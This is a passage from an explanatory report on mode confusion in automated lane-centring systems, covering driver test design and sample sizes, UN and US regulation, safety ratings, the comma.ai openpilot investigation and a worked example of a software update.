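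The figures describe prototypes and an older rival system, so they can't be taken as error rates for cars now on sale. Ford's point about learning is also reasonable, since people know least on their first drive. But understanding the critical parts is a looser standard than knowing the mode at a given moment. Customer feedback is even weaker evidence, because customers can't complain about confusion they haven't noticed.

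A crash near Toledo, Ohio, shows that an owner's account may not settle whether a driving system was on. A Ford engineer in the passenger seat of an F-150 pickup told the company that her husband had tried to switch BlueCruise off because the truck was drifting, but that it would not switch off. Ford says its data show that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds before the crash and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. If Ford is right, the couple may have blamed a system that was already off. The regulator's investigation was still open when the Journal reported this.

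### A test plan for an adaptive system

The Chalmers and BMW participants each drove on one occasion, under rules that did not change. A lane-keeping system that learns or receives updates needs a second test after its behaviour changes. The plan below is for the hypothetical car from the design check, with a hands-free mode added on mapped motorways. Nobody has tried the plan as a whole.

| Part of the test | What the team does |
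|---|---|
| New drivers | Recruits people who have never used lane centring and tells them only what a buyer would hear |
| Experienced drivers | Lends the car to people for three months before their first test |
| First visit | Has each driver meet every change that the system starts itself, in random order |
| Return visit | Invites the same drivers back three months later, with new behaviour in most of the cars |
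| Comparison group | Has some returning drivers use an unchanged car |

The system makes three changes by itself: it switches to standby on a straight road, switches to standby before a bend, and ends hands-free mode when the mapped motorway ends. The team should stage the loss of automated steering before a bend in a simulator or on a test track. A safety driver can produce the other two changes in light traffic.

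A few seconds after one of these changes, the experimenter asks who is steering, what the driver has to do, and how sure the driver is. The experimenter also asks these questions when nothing has changed, to identify drivers who answer "standby" whenever they are asked. Asking after every change could teach drivers about the modes during the test, so for the remaining changes the team relies on the driver's gaze, hands and steering, and reviews the video with the driver afterwards.

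On the return visit, the new software might hold the car closer to the left line, or go into standby sooner on faded paint. Drivers receive only the release notes that customers would get. People also forget things in three months, so without the comparison group the team could not tell forgetting from the effect of the change.

The team should write down its pass criteria before the first drive. Otherwise it can explain away each awkward result as distraction or bad luck. Reasonable criteria would be:

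- A driver counts as confused after naming the wrong mode, or after an action that the driver later explains by a wrong belief about the mode.
- Two people who don't know which software the car had judge each case from the recordings.
- The number of confused drivers after a drop into standby stays within a fixed limit, separately for new and experienced drivers.
- The same limit applies on the return visit.
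- Any case in which the car leaves its lane because the driver thought it was steering leads to a redesign, whatever the totals.

### How many drivers the test needs

Suppose that 60 drivers take the test and none is confused. If the true rate of confusion is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

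(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a test of 60 drivers finds no mode confusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 driver in 20. With the same result from 16 drivers, the number in the Chalmers study, the rate could be as high as 17%. Dividing 3 by the number of drivers gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

A single confused driver among the 60 raises the upper limit on the confusion rate to 7.7%, and two raise it to about 10%. To show a rate below 5%, a 60-driver test must therefore find no confused drivers. Even a design that confuses only 1% of drivers has just a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of passing. A larger test can allow a few confused drivers and still show that the rate is below 5%.

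| Drivers | Confused drivers allowed | Chance that a design with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

Each row shows a true rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 124 new and 124 experienced drivers, a design with a true rate of 1% would pass in both groups about 76% of the time. Applying the limit to all three changes would require six tests, and if the results were independent, the same design would pass all six only about 44% of the time. It makes more sense to apply the formal limit only to the most dangerous change, the drop into standby, and to test the end of hands-free mode to find things to improve.

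Testing each driver more times is no substitute for testing more drivers. Sixty drivers who each meet five changes produce 300 observations, but a driver who misunderstands standby will probably get it wrong every time. If answers from the same driver have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 observations carry about as much information as 136 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3)), and they still cover only 60 people.

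Even a 5% rate may be too high. In the break-even example, drivers missed 1% of the changes into standby, which added 0.3 unsafe events per 1,000 hours. To show a rate below 1%, a team would need to test 299 drivers and find no confusion in any of them. Few teams will run a test that large for every version of the software, so it is easier to reject a bad design with a driver test of ordinary size than to show that a design is good.

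### Whether the results hold after months of use

A short test can exaggerate some kinds of confusion. In the Chalmers study, three drivers were unsure of the mode after Level 3, but only the first time. Wilson's participants switched the system off by accident mostly early in their drives. Kim and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people's learning and use of such systems changed little after a short first exposure, but they accept that their own study, with less than an hour of driving, can't show the effects of prolonged use.

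Other mistakes persist. In Sullivan and Flannagan's study, drivers corrected some of their beliefs about lane-keeping over five weekly drives but remained convinced that their cruise control could detect vehicles of every size. Practice helps most when the car's behaviour exposes the error. Some drivers in the Chalmers study repeatedly switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal and didn't work out why it had switched off.

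In 2017 Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, published an account of her own six months with a Tesla Model S. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The lever for the automation sat just below the one for the indicators, and several times she made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes. Her account covers only one driver, an expert, and one car, but months of practice evidently did not remove the problem.

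Drivers can also perform better in short tests than they will later. In the break-even example, the system dropped into standby 30 times in 1,000 hours, so someone who drives for an hour a day would encounter this about once a month. A test drive with three such changes in an hour keeps the changes fresh in the driver's mind, and being watched also keeps the driver alert. By the fifth month of using the system, the same person may be tired, alone and used to a car that nearly always steers.

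A simulator also distorts the results, because a driver who misses a mode change there faces no danger. It is probably good enough for comparing two displays, since drivers in both groups are equally unafraid, but it is much less reliable for predicting how many owners will miss a change in everyday driving. The three-month loan period in the test plan offers a partial check. After a small random share of mode changes, the car could display a single question, such as who was steering just now. It would wait until the driver has parked or the car is safely back under control. Some drivers will have forgotten by then, and others will ignore the question, but the answers would come from ordinary trips.

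## Approving the system and controlling later changes

A driver test provides evidence about one version of the software. A carmaker can replace that version overnight in every car it has sold, so an approval has to cover later changes as well as the car the examiners drove.

### What an approval has to settle

An approval should establish which changes the carmaker may make freely, which need a new test, and what the carmaker must tell drivers. The scheme suggested below sorts changes by their effect on the driver, which makes more sense than sorting them by the amount of code altered. A single changed number can move the point at which hands-free mode ends, while a completely retrained lane-detection network may leave the driver's job as it was.

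| Change | Does the driver's job change? | New test | What the driver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lane detection, same modes | No | Steering tests on track and road | A line in the release notes |
| Settings learned within fixed limits | No | Tests at each limit, before sale | The current setting and how to reset it |
| A new condition for ending a mode | Yes | Mode-table check and driver test | A message before first use, and another when the mode ends |
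| A new manoeuvre that the system starts | Yes | The same, for every situation in which it can start | The same, with the option to leave it off |

Even the changes in the first row carry some risk, because drivers may watch a more reliable system less closely. The carmaker therefore has to keep collecting data after a change that needed no driver test.

### Three UN regulations

In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, largely under United Nations regulations. Regulation 79 covers steering, including ordinary lane-keeping. Regulation 171 covers more capable Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems, and Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. All three require the car to show whether the system is active.

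| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | Hold the wheel and supervise | Supervise throughout | Take over on request |
| If the driver does not respond | Warning after 15 seconds with hands off, steering ends within about a minute | Escalating warnings, then the car slows to a stop | At least 10 seconds' notice, then the car normally stops itself |
| Override | At most 50 newtons at the wheel rim | Steering, braking or accelerating | Steering, braking, or accelerating while holding the wheel |
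| Lane changes the system starts | Only in emergencies | Under revision | Allowed since amendments of 2023 |

The 50-newton limit in Regulation 79 corresponds to a torque of 9.5 Nm on a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm. That is about three times the 3 Nm threshold in the worked example, so a system can comply with the regulation and still be hard to steer against in a hurry.

Regulation 171 exists because carmakers wanted to sell systems that Regulation 79 did not allow. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, says the new regulation fills this gap with technologically neutral minimum safety requirements. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 22 September 2024. A matching amendment to Regulation 79 took effect the same day, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

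### Manoeuvres the system starts

Governments have revised Regulation 171 repeatedly since then, and they disagree most about manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, such as overtaking. In an amendment tabled in 2025, they removed all references to such manoeuvres so that nobody would think the regulation already allowed them. GlobalAutoRegs records a vote of 41 to 0 on the amendment. The amendment also added guidance for authorities on exchanging reports of incidents and remedies.

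In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) endorsed a draft that would allow these manoeuvres. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) describes the main changes in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. The car would check that the driver was looking ahead. ETSC objects that looking at the road does not prove that the driver is thinking about it. The Philadelphia crash supports this objection, because the car classed the driver as attentive when she was probably using her phone.

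In the debate recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version adds uses rather than correcting safety faults in the last one. This explains the frequent amendments but provides no evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to automated driving.

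GRVA sent the draft to the World Forum, the UN body that adopts vehicle regulations, for a vote in June 2026, and in May it prepared further amendments for a vote in November. GlobalAutoRegs reports a related proposal that would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel. It also lists proposals on how the car detects the limits of its abilities, how it moves between features, and whether the system is off by default. These clauses matter for mode confusion because they govern the changes that drivers have to keep track of.

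Norway's objection is strong. A driver who confirms an overtaking manoeuvre has a reason to check the mirror and can remember confirming it. Under the draft, a driver with hands off the wheel might learn of the manoeuvre only from the display or the car's movement.

### What happens when the software changes

Under the UN regulations, a carmaker must notify the approval authority when it modifies an approved vehicle type. The authority can accept that the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect, or it can require a further test report. Regulation 156 separately covers software updates. The carmaker must keep a record of the software that affects each approval, and change the software's identification number when an update requires a new or extended approval. It must also tell the user what an update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions.

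These rules make it possible to trace which software a car was running, but they don't guarantee that the driver understood it. For example, the owner may accept an update on a phone, and the owner's partner may drive the car the next morning without knowing about it.

### Standards for systems that change

To approve a vehicle, an examiner traditionally tests it against a fixed list of requirements, and later vehicles of the same type count as equivalent. The research roadmap *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama et al., 2022) lists systems whose functions evolve among the open problems in specifying autonomous systems. If a system can change what it does, a complete list of its behaviour goes out of date, and a passed test shows only how the tested version behaved at the time.

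Even a single version of learned software can be hard to test. A conventional controller responds in almost the same way each time the car takes the same bend, whereas a neural network may react to a small difference in light that the examiner did not notice. One of the proposed amendments to Regulation 171 deals with the repeatability of algorithms that do not follow explicit rules.

One proposed remedy is to let the software adapt only within a declared set of operating conditions, such as the types of road, speeds and weather for which the carmaker has shown the system to be safe. Any change that extends those conditions, for example from motorways to country roads, would need a new approval. The car would also have to detect when it is about to leave the declared conditions and return control to the driver in good time.

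The proposal gives the examiner something stable to test, but it protects the driver only if the declaration also covers what the driver must do. An update can keep a system within its old conditions, or even narrow them, and still require hands on the wheel where drivers are used to letting go. The declaration should therefore include the mode table, the override force and the minimum notice before each change.

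Regulators are already moving from fixed requirements towards continuous checks for more highly automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the World Forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, and that its drafters relied more on the carmaker's safety management, a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough), and monitoring and reporting in service. Lane centring would benefit from the same treatment, but its safety case would also need evidence about the driver, which is harder to collect.

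### The United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that driver monitoring urgently needs national performance requirements and that partial automation lacks federal guidelines. It noted that Euro NCAP and a US insurers' body already had stricter tests.

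In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made one new recommendation to the Department of Transportation and three to NHTSA.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including speed limits for the systems, ways to keep drivers engaged, and links with emergency braking and driver monitoring |
| NHTSA | Require Level 2 cars to notify the carmaker of reportable crashes |
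| NHTSA | Require them to record availability, engagement, refused activations, driver alerts and faults |
| NHTSA | Require all new Level 2 cars to have the driver-monitoring improvements that the NTSB asked of Ford |

The NTSB also repeated an earlier request for technology that stops or limits drunk driving. The agency can only make recommendations, and it asked for replies within 90 days. Of its earlier recommendations, it closed three from 2017 on recording and reporting automation data as "unacceptable action", but judged the response to two from 2020 on driver monitoring acceptable.

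The recording requirement would help investigators of mode confusion, who need to know when the system was active and what the driver was told. But the minimum list omits the software version and whether the driver or the car started each mode change, both of which matter for a changing system. Without the version, investigators could not easily tell whether a crash happened under the old rules or the new ones.

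Automatic notification would let manufacturers learn of crashes sooner. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the system to transmit crash data.

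### What safety ratings add

Ratings have partly made up for missing rules. Euro NCAP introduced a rating scheme for assisted driving in 2020. Testers score how well the car steers and controls its speed, and how well it keeps the driver engaged. Engagement covers marketing claims, the displayed status, driver monitoring and whether the car lets the driver steer along with it. A car gets credit for its assistance only up to its engagement score. For this reason, a Tesla Model 3 with very capable assistance was graded only "moderate" that year.

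The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates only the safeguards. Its testers check whether the system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, leaves lane changes to the driver, and stays on when the driver corrects the steering. They also check that automation won't run with the seat belt undone or emergency braking disabled. In its first round of ratings, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor.

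Both schemes reward features that should reduce overreliance, but neither measures how many drivers know which mode is active. A rating is based on the software in the test car, so a later update can make the rating too high or too low.

### Drivers who supervise changing software

After an update, drivers remain responsible for a system they may no longer know. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera argue that drivers of Level 2 cars are vulnerable because they stay legally and morally responsible while lacking "the stable information, training, and control" to manage the risks. They treat this vulnerability as layers that can build up from the car's design, weak regulation, unclear liability and the driver's own circumstances. On that account, an update can add a layer overnight by making the driver's information about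 the system wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues draw on interviews by other researchers. In 2023 Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems, who reported that hands-on-wheel checks were easy to misunderstand or get round. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers, who are paid to supervise automated vehicles. They had learned to brake or take over before the automation made a mistake they expected, and they relied heavily on tips from co-workers.

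Such habits are sensible, but the sociologist Jack Stilgoe has pointed out that they can hide faults from the carmaker. If drivers learn that an update handles one junction badly and switch the system off before they reach it, the carmaker's data will show fewer failures there. A team that monitors an update should therefore also record where and how often drivers switch the system off early.

Mukherjee and colleagues also cite a legal proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a separate "supervisor" role for drivers of such cars. The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the system had given adequate alerts and information about its status. This would give the carmaker a financial reason to announce clearly when an update changes a mode.

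### The comma.ai investigation

Sometimes the software that steers a car doesn't come from the carmaker. The US company comma.ai sells a device that owners install themselves. It runs openpilot, open-source software that provides lane centring and adaptive cruise control on more than 325 car models.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of comma.ai's openpilot, covering about 30,000 devices and five crashes in which equipped cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and eleven others were injured. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the opening document. In it, the agency confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes" and wrote that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The agency also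 quoted the company's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", although the fine print requires an alert driver who can take over at any time.

In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two rear-seat passengers died. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of the software modified by someone outside the company. The company's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control. NHTSA has not yet established which combination of device and software was active in each crash, and it has not found a defect.

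The crashes resemble those involving BlueCruise, and nothing published so far points to mode confusion. The case matters here because the usual controls on updates assume that one company writes the software, knows which version each car runs and can change it back. None of this is true of a modified copy. Castillo (2026) notes in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* that many Rivian owners use the device on roads where Rivian's own system won't work. Those drivers have to learn two sets of limits for one car, and Rivian's manual covers only one set.

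An authority could require such devices to record their software version and block modified code that changes driver monitoring or the override. Blocking all modified code would be easier to enforce, but it would also shut out volunteers who find and repair faults.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical car from the design check has a hands-free mode that ends only where the mapped motorway ends. The carmaker finds that the car sometimes follows old lane markings at roadworks, so it writes an update that ends hands-free mode when the car detects roadworks ahead. The car keeps steering, but the driver now has to hold the wheel.

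This update changes the driver's job, so the team goes back to the mode table. A rule based only on operating conditions would allow the update because it narrows the conditions for hands-free driving.

| Event | Old software | Update, first draft | Update after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped motorway ends | Hands-required mode | Hands-required mode | Hands-required mode |
| Roadworks ahead | Stays hands-free | Hands-required mode | Hands-required mode |
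| Hands still off after 10 seconds | Alerts escalate and the car slows | Standby | Alerts escalate and the car slows |
| Roadworks end | Stays hands-free | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode until the driver presses "on" |

The team assumes that owners believe hands-free mode lasts until the motorway ends. In the first draft, a driver who believes this and misses the message still has their hands off the wheel when the system stops steering between two barriers. During the check, the team also finds that hands-free mode returns by itself after the roadworks. The team changes both behaviours, and has to make sure that drivers do not take "on" to mean that hands-free driving is available where it is not.

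Existing owners are at greater risk than new buyers because they have learned the old rule. The team tests 124 of them at mock roadworks on a track and checks, a few seconds after the mode changes, whether they think hands-free mode is still active. At most two may make this mistake. As in the earlier test plan, this would show that the true error rate is below 5%. Some owners keep the old software as a comparison group.

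When a driver first starts hands-free mode after the update, the car displays "Hands-free now also ends at roadworks". The message appears once for each driver profile, because the person who accepted the update may not be driving. At the roadworks, the car sounds a tone and shows "Roadworks: hold the wheel". Under the UN rules, the carmaker must also notify the approval authority, which decides whether to require a new test report. In the United States, the carmaker doesn't need permission for the update.

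The carmaker then sends the update to a small part of the fleet. In a month, these cars pass roadworks 50,000 times in what would have been hands-free mode, and the steering goes wrong 200 times. With the old software, drivers let the car cross a line in 5% of such cases. With the update, the rate is 2% for drivers who are holding the wheel and 25% for those who are late to take hold, because many of them are still reading the message.

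| | Old software | Update, 6% take hold late | Update, 20% take hold late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering errors with hands on the wheel | 0 | 188 | 160 |
| Steering errors with hands off | 200 | 12 | 40 |
| Line crossings | 10 | 6.8 | 13.2 |

If *L* is the share of drivers who are late, the update breaks even when:

0.25 × *L* + 0.02 × (1 − *L*) = 0.05, so *L* ≈ 0.13

The update is worse than the old software if more than 13% of drivers are late to take the wheel. The team might set its limit at 10% to leave a margin. It should monitor late takeovers rather than line crossings, because a difference between 10 crossings and 7 could easily be due to chance. With about 1,700 passages a day, one day's data would measure a late share of 6% to within about one percentage point, or a little more because some drivers pass several roadworks.

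The team should report first encounters with roadworks separately, because the monthly average can obscure poor results there. Suppose 15% of drivers are late at their first roadworks and 4% at each later one. Over five roadworks the average is about 6%, well below the limit, even though the first encounter was more dangerous than with the old software.

If the limit is exceeded, restoring the old software would mean that drivers have to relearn how the car behaves. Some have learned that the car alerts them when they need to hold the wheel at roadworks. The old software gives no alert, and they may take this to mean that they can let go. It would be safer to make hands-free mode unavailable on motorways with known roadworks until a better version is ready, and to tell drivers why.

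### Quick repairs and the cost of relearning

A strong argument for frequent updates is that a carmaker that knows how to prevent a crash should not wait for next year's model. Tesla sent out six updates to Summon, a feature that moves a parked car without a driver at the wheel, while NHTSA was investigating it. NHTSA then closed the case because incidents were few and minor, but Electrek reports that the agency did not rule out a defect.

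However, an update may not fix the problem it was meant to address. After Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software was adequate, including whether it dealt with misuse and mode confusion. Investigators could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the recall, according to Fortune (2024).

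Waymo's driverless taxis are a similar example, but without a supervising driver. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents with stopped school buses came after the company had installed its software remedy. The remedy did not necessarily make things worse, because the count also depends on how long each period lasted and how many vehicles were driving. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

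A large and lasting benefit from an update soon outweighs the risk added while drivers relearn the system. In the hypothetical roadworks update, with 200 steering errors per 50,000 passages, first encounters produce 10.9 line crossings and later ones 5.8, compared with 10 under the old software. The lower risk at a driver's second roadworks more than offsets the extra risk at the first. An update that only makes hands-free mode more convenient has no such benefit to offset the confusion it causes.

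Carmakers should therefore release repairs that don't change the driver's job as soon as they pass their technical tests. A repair that does change the driver's job should wait until it has been tested with drivers. If the fault is too dangerous to leave in place that long, the carmaker should switch the function off in the meantime. Changes made for convenience can be released together, perhaps once a year, so that drivers learn one new set of rules at a time and can get used to it before the next.
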